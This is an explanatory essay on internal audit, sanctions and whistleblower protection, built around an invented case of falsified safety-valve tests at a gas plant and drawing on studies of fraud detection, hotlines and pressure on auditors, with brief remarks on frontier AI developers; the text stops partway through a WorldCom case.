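# Internal audit, sanctions and whistleblower protection in organisations that control powerful technologies

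## What do internal audit, sanctions and whistleblower protection each do?

Banks, nuclear plants, airlines and companies that train advanced AI all rely on internal mechanisms to catch and correct wrongdoing. An internal audit unit checks the organisation's controls and reports to the board, independently of the managers it checks. A consequence mechanism is the set of rules and procedures for deciding what sanctions, if any, the people responsible for a breach will face. Whistleblower protection is the set of laws and company rules that protect workers from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing or danger. An organisation can have all of these on paper and still leave a known problem uncorrected for years.

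An invented case shows how internal audit, sanctions and whistleblower protection connect. An engineer works at a plant that stores toxic gas in pressurised tanks. Safety valves must open before a tank bursts, and technicians test each valve twice a year. She realises from the test records that someone made up the readings for twelve valves, because they are identical to the third decimal place and dated on a day when the test rig was away for repair.

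She tells her supervisor, which makes her a whistleblower, meaning a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation. Her supervisor has a delivery to meet and tells her the valves have never failed. She then goes to the compliance department, whose staff check that the plant follows the law and its own procedures. They raise the matter with the head of operations, a senior manager (an executive with authority over a whole function or company). He signs a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision to leave a known weakness in place, in this case until the next planned shutdown.

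Some months later, internal auditors sample the test records and notice the same thing. They report it, and the head of operations promises new tests, but a year later the auditors find more invented readings. This is a repeat finding, a weakness or breach that reappears after someone has reported it or declared it fixed. The head of internal audit takes it to the audit committee, a group of board members who receive internal audit's reports and are normally independent of management. The committee can press for real tests. It can also ask the board to dismiss the head of operations, cancel his bonus, or recover pay he has already received (clawback).

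Meanwhile the supervisor has moved the engineer to night shifts and taken her off the promotion list. If he did this because of her report, it is retaliation. Her legal remedy depends on whether she made a protected disclosure, which is a report whose content, recipient and motive or belief meet the legal conditions. She writes to the safety regulator, whose inspectors can demand the records and, unlike the people she had to rely on before, are not paid by the company.

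### The three lines model

The supervisor, the compliance staff and the auditors each had a chance to stop the falsification. The three lines model is the standard description of their duties. Operating managers are responsible for the risks, risk and compliance staff advise and challenge those managers, and internal audit checks both groups. The model came from finance. British regulators noted in 2003 that many firms already worked this way, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by the risk-software vendor Protecht. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, spread the model in 2013 as three lines "of defense" and dropped the last two words in 2020. The IIA released a further version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Protecht judges it not materially different from the 2020 version.

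The second line is weaker than an organisation chart suggests. The IIA conceded in its 2020 text that second-line roles "are never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". The compliance staff at the gas plant could question the head of operations but not overrule him, and they worked for the same chief executive. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the 2026 statement describes second-line staff as separate enough from operations to notice patterns, which is still some way short of independence.

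Critics doubt that the categories are much use. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, objects that the new wording for the second line ("specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge") fits almost anybody. An information-security team does first-line work when it operates controls, but it also monitors and challenges the controls that others operate. He asks what decision of a board or senior manager the model would change. He has a point about the second line, but his question has an answer for the third, because the model settles whom the auditor works for.

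An auditor who reports to the head of operations has to rely on that person to pass on criticism of their own work. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) therefore require the chief audit executive, who leads internal audit, to have a direct line to the board. The board authorises the executive's appointment and removal, and meets them without senior managers present at least once a year, preferably every quarter. The IIA's examples of interference include managers handing over information late, blocking access to people or premises, cutting the audit budget, and pressing auditors to change a finding.

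This independence is incomplete even in the formal rules. The chief audit executive usually reports to a manager for day-to-day administration, ideally the chief executive, because that rank makes it easier to challenge other executives. Under the same standards, senior management runs the chief audit executive's appraisal and pay review, with input from the board. A chief audit executive who takes a finding about the chief executive to the board may therefore later have their pay reviewed by the chief executive.

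Independence also limits what internal auditors can do. The IIA explains that they stay independent by taking no management decisions, because otherwise they would soon be auditing their own work. They can establish that the valve records are false, but managers and the board decide whether to close the plant, replace the valves or dismiss anyone.

Auditors can be independent and still work with the risk and compliance functions. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) reports a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% of organisations had not begun to coordinate these functions or were at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature arrangement. Wolters Kluwer sells software for coordinating this work, so the numbers deserve some caution. At the gas plant, poor coordination could mean that the engineer's complaint sits in a compliance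 file the auditors never open, and their first finding seems new although the engineer had already reported the problem.

### Internal and external audit

External auditors have a narrower job. They belong to an outside accounting firm and examine the company's financial statements. Their duties on fraud follow from that task. The international standard, *ISA 240 (Revised)* from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), concerns the auditor's responsibilities relating to fraud "in an Audit of Financial Statements". The public tends to expect more, and in 2020 the board published a discussion paper on the difference between what people think auditors do about fraud and what auditors must actually do, according to IAASB's *Proposed ISA 240 Revised* (2024). Under the revised standard, auditors are to put more weight on fraud when they assess risk and be more open in their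 reports on publicly traded companies. It takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). Even then, an external auditor will have little reason to open the valve test log unless the false readings hide a cost large enough to distort the accounts.

Both kinds of auditor work with the audit committee. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to bar companies from stock exchanges unless independent directors sit on the committee and it selects and oversees the external auditor. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and it must set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* describes this channel as being for concerns about questionable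 accounting or auditing matters. A company may let staff use the same hotline for safety reports, but the rule does not require this, and it applies only to listed companies. The only route to the board that federal law guarantees may therefore not cover a safety report from the engineer at the gas plant.

### Fraud, misconduct and lawful danger

The invented readings are a clear case of fraud. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) gives the current definition of fraud as an intentional act, marked by such things as deceit, concealment, forgery or violation of trust, that people or organisations commit to gain an unjust or illegal personal or commercial advantage. The 2017 definition began with "any illegal act". Under the newer wording, an auditor needs evidence of intent, but she can call the valve log fraudulent without first working out whether a court would convict.

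Suppose instead that a technician misread the schedule, missed the tests and left the log blank. He broke a procedure but deceived nobody. Auditors would record a compliance failure, since the IIA defines compliance as adherence to laws, regulations, contracts, policies, procedures and other requirements. Misconduct is any culpable breach of a rule or duty, with or without deceit, so it includes fraud. A supervisor who openly orders his team to skip the tests commits misconduct. The technician who misread a date probably doesn't, and punishing him as if he had would teach his colleagues to falsify the log when they miss a test.

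In another version of the case, the technicians test every valve on time and log the true results, and every valve meets the legal standard. But the standard dates from when the tanks held half as much gas, and engineers warn that the valves can't release pressure fast enough. The head of operations listens to them and carries on. People may die as a result, even though he has broken no rule and lied to no one.

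None of the mechanisms works well in this case. The IIA's glossary defines a finding as a gap between the evaluation criteria and the actual condition of whatever the auditors are examining, so auditors can't record a finding without a criterion. A consequence mechanism normally requires a breach. Laws differ on whether a worker who reports a lawful danger has made a protected disclosure. The one criterion auditors can still use is the board's own risk appetite, the types and amount of risk the organisation is willing to accept. If the board has stated in writing that it will not tolerate a foreseeable release of gas, the head of operations has exceeded that appetite and the auditors can record a finding. If the board has also knowingly accepted the danger, the objection has to come from outside.

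### From observation to action

Audits without consequences produce repeat findings. The head of operations lost nothing by ignoring the first finding, whereas running real tests would have meant losing a delivery. But adding heavy sanctions without protecting the people who report can make matters worse. If a technician would lose his job over a false reading, and the colleague who reported him would lose hers too, both have good reason to say nothing and to hide the log from the auditors.

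A small calculation makes the dependence visible. The numbers are illustrative and no survey stands behind them. Suppose staff report 50% of the breaches they observe, 60% of those reports reach the board, investigators substantiate 70% of the ones that do, and 50% of substantiated reports lead to action. Out of 100 observed breaches, 50 produce a report, 30 reach the board, 21 hold up and between 10 and 11 have any consequence:

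0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.105

No single stage looks disgraceful, and yet nearly nine breaches in ten go nowhere. Improving one link helps less than one might hope.

| Change to the illustrative chain | Share of observed breaches acted on |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.5% |
| Staff report 75% of what they observe, up from 50% | 15.8% |
| Every report reaches the board | 17.5% |
| Investigators substantiate every report that reaches the board | 15.0% |
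| Every substantiated report leads to action | 21.0% |
| All four links improve by ten percentage points | 20.2% |

The share of observed breaches that lead to action is the product of the rates at each stage, so raising any one rate by half raises the result by half. The stages with the lowest rates have the most room to improve. Even if the board acted on every proven case, 79% of observed breaches would still lead to no action, and modest gains at every stage would achieve almost as much as that change.

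The same arithmetic shows how people can keep breaking the rules for years. If a manager commits five breaches, all seen by colleagues, and each has an independent 10.5% chance of leading to action, the chance that none does is 0.895⁵, or about 57%. Doubling the chance of action per breach to 21% lowers that figure to about 31%.

In reality the links are not independent, because tougher sanctions can lead people to conceal breaches. Suppose the board acts on 80% of substantiated reports instead of 50%, but fear of what will happen to colleagues or to oneself cuts reporting from 50% to 30%. The share of observed breaches that lead to action is then 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 10.1%, slightly lower than before. The change would still look like a success to the directors, since they would see fewer proven breaches (about 13 per 100 observed, down from 21) and would punish most of them.

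The chain simplifies in three ways. It starts with breaches that somebody observed, but internal auditors can also find breaches that no one saw or reported. It counts even a mild warning letter as action. It also treats reaching the board as a single step, although a report about a senior manager has to get past that manager or his friends. Lipman argued in *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee* that the hotlines of listed companies had mostly failed to get managers to bypass the chief executive, and cited a 2011 survey, now old, in which only 6% of employees would use a hotline.

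### What is different about powerful technologies

Many of the controls described above were developed to manage financial risks, where owners bear much of the loss if controls fail. With a dangerous technology, the harm can fall on outsiders, as when a gas release kills people living nearby. Suppose, in another invented example, that an accident would do 10 billion dollars of damage, the company is worth 1 billion, and a precaution costing 50 million a year would remove a 2% annual chance of the accident. Shareholders can lose at most the 1 billion, so the precaution is worth 20 million a year to them, less than it costs. Counting everyone's losses, it is worth 200 million a year. A board that faithfully serves its shareholders can therefore make a dangerous decision lawfully and honestly. The IIA does tell internal auditors to consider the interests of the public, including safety, but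 an auditor who reports only to that board has no one else to raise the concern with if the directors disagree.

Secrecy complicates things further, because some of it is justified. Disclosing which valves are weak could help a saboteur. A frontier AI developer, which trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, has reason to guard them against theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) weighs information security against independence in choosing who should do the auditing. Employees already work within the company's security but depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm depends on it less, but secrets could also leak from that firm. Confidentiality rules that protect a design from thieves can also hide a false test record from people living nearby, and they make it riskier for a worker to show anyone the evidence.

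Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably in AI models and go unnoticed, and that the risks are inherently difficult to assess. He still recommends internal audit, but warns that senior management can capture it and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. A developer can also let an outside organisation, known as an external assessor, examine its safety using its systems or records. But without legal powers, the assessor sees only what the developer chooses to show.

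Much therefore depends on employees, who may be the only people close enough to see a problem and expert enough to recognise it. Because there are so few of them, they are also easy to identify. If six people worked on an experiment and an anonymous report describes it in detail, their manager can quickly guess who wrote it.

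## Who discovers misconduct, and do internal reporting channels work?

Employees often see misconduct first, but someone else may expose it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) investigates who exposed large American corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004.

The three economists began with 2,171 securities class actions, which are lawsuits that shareholders bring together over misleading statements by a company. Law firms file these suits almost automatically after a share price falls sharply, so the list is unlikely to miss a fraud big enough to move the price. Because the list also includes weak claims, the economists kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases. They then dropped suits that judges dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits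 about the conduct of outsiders such as analysts. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which managers could not have known the bad news when they made their optimistic statements, which left 216. None of these ended in a verdict and almost none in an admission, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud.

For each case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first prompted its exposure. Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, does not meet this test because the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had already started the scandal. As a check, they looked at share prices around the dates they had picked and found an average two-day fall of 20%, which suggests that investors were learning something new.

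The company itself revealed the fraud in 64 of the 216 cases, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The other 152 cases divide as follows, with the smallest groups omitted.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Press | 13% |
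| Industry regulators | 13% |
| External auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Employees uncovered more cases than any other group, but their 17% of 152 is only about 26 cases, or 12% of the full 216. The people whose job is to check the accounts uncovered fewer. Part of the reason is that employees come across evidence in the course of ordinary work, while investors and securities regulators have to look for it. At the power company Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee discovered misconduct by management while trying to maintain operational safety standards.

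Financial incentives also affect who exposes fraud. A federal law pays people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of what it recovers, and such fraud is common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. External auditors had a financial incentive to stay silent. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they were dismissed, forced to resign or given significantly different duties for exposing the fraud.

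The figures omit much of what internal controls achieve, because a fraud that internal auditors catch early and managers stop doesn't lower the share price or lead to a lawsuit. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge this, so they draw no conclusion about how well internal controls work.

### Frauds that nobody finds

A sample of exposed frauds also can't show how many stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After Enron, all of them came under suspicion and had to find a new auditor, and journalists and short sellers went through their accounts looking for more fraud. The paper compares how many frauds that began before the end of November 2001 surfaced at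 Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

For any group of companies,

exposed frauds per 100 companies = frauds per 100 companies × chance that a fraud comes to light

Two assumptions turn this into an estimate. The first is that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies. The second is that all the fraud at Andersen's clients came out once the scrutiny began, so that their chance of exposure was 1. Dividing the equation for other companies by the one for Andersen's clients then gives

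chance of exposure in normal times = exposed frauds per 100 other companies ÷ exposed frauds per 100 former Andersen clients

Suppose, hypothetically, that fraud surfaced at 1 in 100 other companies and at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients. If both groups had cheated equally often, two frauds at the other companies must have stayed hidden for every one exposed. The actual ratio of the first rate to the second varies with the definition of fraud. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors revealed, 0.34 for corrected accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that led to SEC enforcement. Dyck and colleagues settle on 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45) and infer that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (7% to 14%). An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), put detection at one quarter and the share of fraudulent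 companies at one in seven.

The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they committed 50% more fraud, the chance of exposure in normal times rises from 33% to 50%, and much of the estimated hidden fraud disappears. The assumption that all of their fraud came out matters less, because an error there would make the estimate of hidden fraud too low. If only 80% came out, for example, the chance of exposure falls to about 27%.

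Dyck and colleagues tested that claim on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no statistically significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. The result was the same in Texas, where Enron had its headquarters and where other researchers had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office. Four of the eight measures count only frauds that eventually surfaced, so they are weak evidence about concealment. The other four are more useful because they are based on scores for suspicious patterns in published accounts. On these, Andersen's clients did about as well as other companies or better.

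Neither assumption accounts for the possibility that nervous new auditors demanded corrections that calmer auditors would have let pass, which would make Andersen's former clients look worse than they were. One third is still a reasonable working figure for accounting fraud at large listed companies, though the real uncertainty is wider than the published interval. The method provides no evidence about how often falsified safety tests are discovered.

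### What fraud examiners see

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers more ordinary cases. It deals with occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's money or property. ACFE's examiners described 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000.

Tips started 43% of the cases. Internal audit found 15%, routine review by managers 13%, and external audit no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips started roughly a quarter of all the cases. Most of the other tips came from customers and suppliers. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32%).

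A typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. In organisations with a formal reporting channel, the median fraud lasted 11 months and caused a loss of $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in those without one. Organisations that set up a reporting channel probably have better controls in other ways too, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the channel.

The differences by rank are large.

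| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median duration | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Dismissed | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| No internal punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Executives steal more and for longer, and they are six times as likely as other staff to escape internal punishment. Leniency may not explain all of that gap, because ACFE groups owners with executives, and a company can hardly dismiss its owner. Evidence on senior managers' careers is needed to determine whether listed companies are also lenient with them.

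About 14% of perpetrators had previously been disciplined for fraud. Roughly two thirds of these, or about one in eleven of all perpetrators, had been disciplined by the same employer they later defrauded.

These are survey results, and ACFE says they don't represent all occupational fraud. The survey drew 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which raises the reported losses. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud, so unsolved frauds are missing. Frauds still running are also missing, so the true median duration is probably longer than 12 months. The United States and Canada supplied 43% of the cases.

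The shares for each detection method are easy to misread because they count only frauds that were detected. Internal auditors found 15% of these frauds, but nobody knows how many others they examined and missed, or how many they deterred. Audit's share could also be low, and the share for tips high, because auditors spend most of their time on matters other than fraud.

The definition matters even more for dangerous technologies. Whoever invented the valve readings at the gas plant in the earlier example saved the company a delivery and took nothing from it, so the case would not qualify for the survey. Managers have less reason to want to hear about misconduct that helps the employer meet a target. A reporting channel that works well against theft may therefore work badly in such cases.

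### Testing the hotlines

Hotlines are common. ACFE found one at 66% of the defrauded organisations in the United States and Canada and at 78% in Western Europe. To find out whether hotlines work, Soltes contacted nearly 250 companies himself (*The Difficulty of Being Good*, 2018; final version published as *Paper Versus Practice*, 2020).

He sent each company four inquiries, one each about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each inquiry described a worry about possible misconduct and asked what to do, so he could observe the company's answer. He could not have done this with a plain accusation, because companies resolve those privately.

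When Soltes tested company hotlines, he found twelve kinds of obstacle, including disconnected phone lines, emails that bounced and web links that led to the wrong page. One company in five had at least one of them, and many of the obstacles would have prevented a report. They persist partly because nobody is required to test the hotlines. Auditors traditionally don't do so when they assess internal controls, and regulators usually haven't either. Soltes suggests that investigators call a company's hotline before giving the company credit for having one.

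Once an inquiry got through, more than 90% of companies answered in good time, and they took harassment and discrimination about as seriously as financial matters. Soltes concludes that critics of hotlines overstate how routinely companies neglect reports. But when the inquiry was about bribery, companies whose characteristics predicted weak internal controls were more likely to tell the writer to go ahead without asking for details.

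About 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports, typically by telling callers that they could withhold their names but should preferably give them. Names help investigators ask follow-up questions. But companies with predicted control weaknesses or a recent record of violations were more likely to discourage anonymity, and their callers have the most reason to want it.

A prompt answer to a report does not mean that anyone will investigate it. Soltes makes this distinction and cites an account by the forensic audit manager of ADT, a security-systems company. ADT's hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, and before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and following up the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

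The test was also easy, because Soltes had no job to lose and a company can answer a request for advice without acting against anyone. The test does not show how the same companies would have handled a report that accused their head of operations by name.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies whose staff reported more faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

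Companies with more internal reports tend to face fewer lawsuits, although one might expect more misconduct to produce more of both. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch's summary of their research, interprets heavy use of the system as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems before they turn into lawsuits. An employee who reports harassment and sees the company stop it has less reason to hire a lawyer, and a manager who hears of a false invoice early can correct it before the accounts are published.

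This is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it, because nobody randomly assigned companies to encourage reports. A company with competent managers may both publicise its hotline and treat its staff well, and the good treatment alone would keep it out of court. According to an account of the findings in NAVEX Global (2018), the heavier users were also typically older and more profitable companies. Researchers can adjust for age and profit, but hardly for the decency of the people in charge. Causation could also run the other way, if workers who have watched their company fight every claim in court decide that the hotline is a waste of time. All the companies were also customers of one vendor, which gains from the conclusion that more reporting is good for business.

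Report totals also need careful interpretation because they combine different kinds of complaint. Welch told JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting* that the largest group concerns human resources. In an older study of nearly 200,000 reports from 500 organisations, described in CFO magazine, corruption and fraud made up only 10%. A company's total may therefore rise or fall because of disputes over shifts and rude supervisors, while reports of serious danger stay at zero.

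The evidence shows that a high number of reports is not bad news by itself. According to NAVEX Global, compliance officers told the researchers that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling its staff about the hotline.

### What a low count means

The directors of two hypothetical companies of equal size could both see 16 reports in a year, even if staff committed 20 breaches at the first company and 100 at the second. This would happen if colleagues reported 80% of the breaches at the first and 16% at the second.

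Fear is one reason employees at the second company stay silent. Another is the belief that management won't change anything, which Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* offers as an explanation for low report counts. Protection from retaliation does little for someone who expects to be ignored. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), which describes a laboratory experiment with mild and hesitant punishment, warns that such systems may even do harm by giving a false impression of compliance where misconduct is widespread.

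Internal audit can tell the two companies apart. Suppose auditors at each company examine a random quarter of the work, chosen without using the hotline reports, and find every breach in it. At the first company they find 5 breaches, 4 of which staff had already reported. At the second they find 25, of which staff had also reported 4. The reporting rates are therefore 80% and 16%, and dividing each company's 16 reports by its rate gives true totals of 20 and 100 breaches.

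In practice, auditors miss some breaches, and the ones they find tend to be the ones colleagues also notice. The overlap between audit findings and internal reports then overstates the reporting rate and understates the amount of misconduct. The method also fails when auditors can't recognise a breach, which is a real danger in a highly technical field. Even so, it is a clear warning if audits find many breaches that nobody had reported.

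Several other figures help, and most companies could collect them cheaply.

| Figure | Points towards good conduct | Points towards fear or futility |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff survey | Few people saw a breach | Many saw one and few reported it |
| First person told | Usually a manager, with the hotline as a fallback | Usually the hotline, a regulator or a journalist |
| Time to close a case, and result | Short, with action on proven reports | Long, with little or no action |
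| Reporters' pay and promotion afterwards | In line with their colleagues' | Worse than their colleagues' |

No single figure shows whether internal reporting channels work. In the study that CFO described, almost two thirds of the reports reached the hotline before anyone had told a manager, 65% were serious enough to investigate and 46% led to some action. The first figure suggests little trust in managers, and the last suggests that the hotline was useful. Besides the number of reports, Stubben and Welch examined how detailed each one was, how thoroughly managers reviewed it, how long the review took and what came of it.

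A year without reports is harder to interpret in a small organisation. Suppose the normal rate is 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, and reports arrive independently. A company of 1,000 would expect 15 a year, and the chance of receiving none would be e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, so a year with none would be a reason to check whether the hotline works. A research unit of 50 people would expect 0.75, and the chance of none would be e⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 47%. If its directors received no reports in a year, they could infer little about staff conduct or fear of reporting, and would have to ask staff directly.

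## What happens to an internal audit finding?

Internal auditors can find a breach that no employee has dared to report, but their finding has to go through the managers they criticise before anyone fixes the breach. The IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since 9 January 2025, set rules for the whole process, from choosing what to audit to closing the finding. At the invented gas plant, where technicians made up readings for twelve safety valves, everyone could follow most of these rules without fixing the problem.

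### Choosing what to audit, and testing it

The plant's chief audit executive bases her annual plan on an assessment of the company's risks. The board approves the plan, and she must discuss with the board and senior managers why she has left out any high-risk area. They also contribute to the risk assessment, so the head of operations can influence the audit before it begins. He may tell her that valve testing has run smoothly for years, that an audit would tie up his technicians in the busiest season, and that purchasing needs her attention more. If she believes him, the false readings stay hidden without anyone suppressing anything.

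Suppose she audits the valves anyway. The plant tests each of its 240 valves twice a year, producing 480 records, of which 12 are false. If the auditors check a random sample of 60 records, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one false reading. With 25 records, the chance is about 48%. A budget cut that shrinks the sample can therefore lead auditors to miss every false record and issue a clean report, even if every statement in it is true.

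Even auditors who draw a false record in their sample will recognise it only if they think to compare the test dates with the test rig's repair log, because a single invented reading looks like any other.

### Rating the finding

Under the Standards, auditors rank findings by how likely a problem is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. The chief audit executive chooses the method, often a scale of high, medium and low. At the plant, everyone agrees that a burst tank could kill people, so they argue about how likely a burst is. The head of operations points out that no valve has ever failed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody ran the tests that would have revealed a weak valve. The auditors still rate the finding medium.

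The wording changes too, as the finding moves from one document to the next.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Auditors' notes | Technicians invented readings for twelve safety valves while the test rig was away |
| Draft report | Twelve safety valve readings cannot be genuine |
| Final report | Weaknesses in record-keeping for valve tests |
| Summary for the audit committee | Maintenance records: one medium finding, remedy agreed |

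Each edit has a legitimate reason. The auditors can't prove which technician invented which reading, so they drop the accusation. The head of operations asks for neutral language, and a committee with forty findings to review wants one line on each. Talking to managers also helps auditors correct mistakes, such as misreading a repair log. But the line that reaches the directors mentions neither safety valves nor invented readings, and few directors will think to ask about them.

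The downgrade also means that the plant's audit committee will read only a summary of the finding, whereas it reads high-rated findings in full. Auditors must match their follow-up effort to a finding's significance, so a medium rating leads to a lighter check on the repair.

### Remedy, deadline and closure

The final report must name the people responsible for the remedy and the date by which they should finish. Auditors are also supposed to look for the root cause, with management where possible. The head of operations promises to retest the twelve valves and retrain the technicians by 31 March, but this doesn't address the root cause, which is that the plant has only one test rig and no slack in its schedule. When the rig is away for repair, a technician must either miss the test or invent the result.

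In April an auditor asks for proof and receives twelve new test certificates and an attendance sheet from the training course, all genuine. The Standards require her to confirm that managers have carried out the agreed actions, and they have, so she closes the finding. In the autumn the rig breaks down again and technicians invent nine readings for other valves. The auditors discover the false readings the following spring.

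She could have caught this sooner by keeping the finding open through the next round of tests, choosing valves at random and watching the technicians test them. That takes months, during which the finding counts against the head of operations and adds to her own unfinished work, so both of them would rather close it.

If auditors record a repeat finding as a new problem, it gets a new number and a new deadline, and the tracking system no longer connects it to the original. The committee might hear that managers closed 38 of the year's 40 findings (95%) on time. That figure is accurate, but it measures how many promised actions managers completed. To learn whether the problems went away, the committee would need to know how many closed findings were still fixed when auditors retested them, and which managers had the most repeat findings.

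Delay can have the same effect as a false closure. For example, a head of operations might ask for three more months because the budget is late, then another three because the supplier is late. Each new date takes the finding off the overdue list. When managers miss a deadline, auditors must obtain and record an explanation. The chief audit executive must then decide whether senior management's delay or inaction amounts to accepting a risk beyond what the organisation tolerates, even if nobody has signed an acceptance.

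### When a manager accepts the risk

Openly accepting a risk is often sensible. Every organisation leaves some weaknesses alone because fixing them would cost more than the harm they could cause. But if the chief audit executive concludes that a manager has accepted a risk beyond the organisation's appetite or tolerance, she must discuss it with senior management, and if they don't resolve it, she must take it to the board. Under the Standards, she is not responsible for resolving the risk herself. If the board sides with the head of operations, she has fulfilled her duty even though the valves remain untested.

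The board's stated risk appetite helps her only if it is specific. Both sides can quote a "low appetite for safety incidents" in their favour, but a limit such as "no pressurised tank operates with an untested safety valve" would settle the matter in hers.

Risk acceptances also add up, which is easy to miss when managers sign them one at a time. If a company has 20 of them, each with an independent 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% a year. Somebody has to review the whole list and remove acceptances whose reason no longer applies.

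### How often executives put pressure on auditors

Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, studied political pressure on internal auditors in *The Politics of Internal Auditing*, a project for the IIA's research foundation. They surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America and also held interviews and focus groups, according to the Wisconsin School of Business article *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 55% of respondents had received at least one request to omit or change a finding. Of the respondents, 32% had been asked to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

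In the second kind of case, an executive uses the auditors against an employee. If they audited the gas plant's engineer and her expense claims a month after her complaint, the audit would look routine.

Rittenberg sometimes blamed ineffective audit committees. The Journal of Accountancy describes other cases in which company lawyers wanted to protect an executive, and auditors felt pressure to keep a finding from certain people, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. A finding can therefore fail to reach a director because someone has decided to protect the director from knowing about it.

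A larger survey, which the IIA ran in 2015 with 14,518 respondents from 166 countries, found a lower figure. CFO reports that 23% had experienced pressure to change or suppress a finding, while another 11% preferred not to answer. Part of the gap is probably because only about a quarter of the respondents were chief audit executives, while 44% were ordinary staff, whom a chief executive is less likely to contact directly. Of the chief audit executives who had felt pressure, 87% named at least one of the chief executive, the finance chief and the top operations officer as a source.

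Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people with a grievance may be keener to respond. The university's announcement describes executives as forcing auditors to manipulate findings, but the surveys counted attempts, so their percentages don't show how many auditors gave in. Some were punished for refusing. *Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'* (King, 2022) reports that 14% of respondents to a survey at an IIA conference had suffered some sanction for an unfavourable report, from bullying by peers to a lost promotion or dismissal.

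The Standards require internal auditors to show "professional courage", which the IIA's (2024) guide to the new requirements describes as telling the truth and acting appropriately even in difficult situations. This duty relies on the auditor's character, whereas direct access to the board is a structural safeguard.

### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company that went bankrupt in 2002, is the best-known case in favour of that access. Its largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written for a special committee of the board, describes how Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, made these costs look smaller. In 1999 and 2000 his staff improperly drew down reserves set aside for expected bills. When they had no large reserves left, they moved line costs into asset accounts,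 as if WorldCom had bought equipment.

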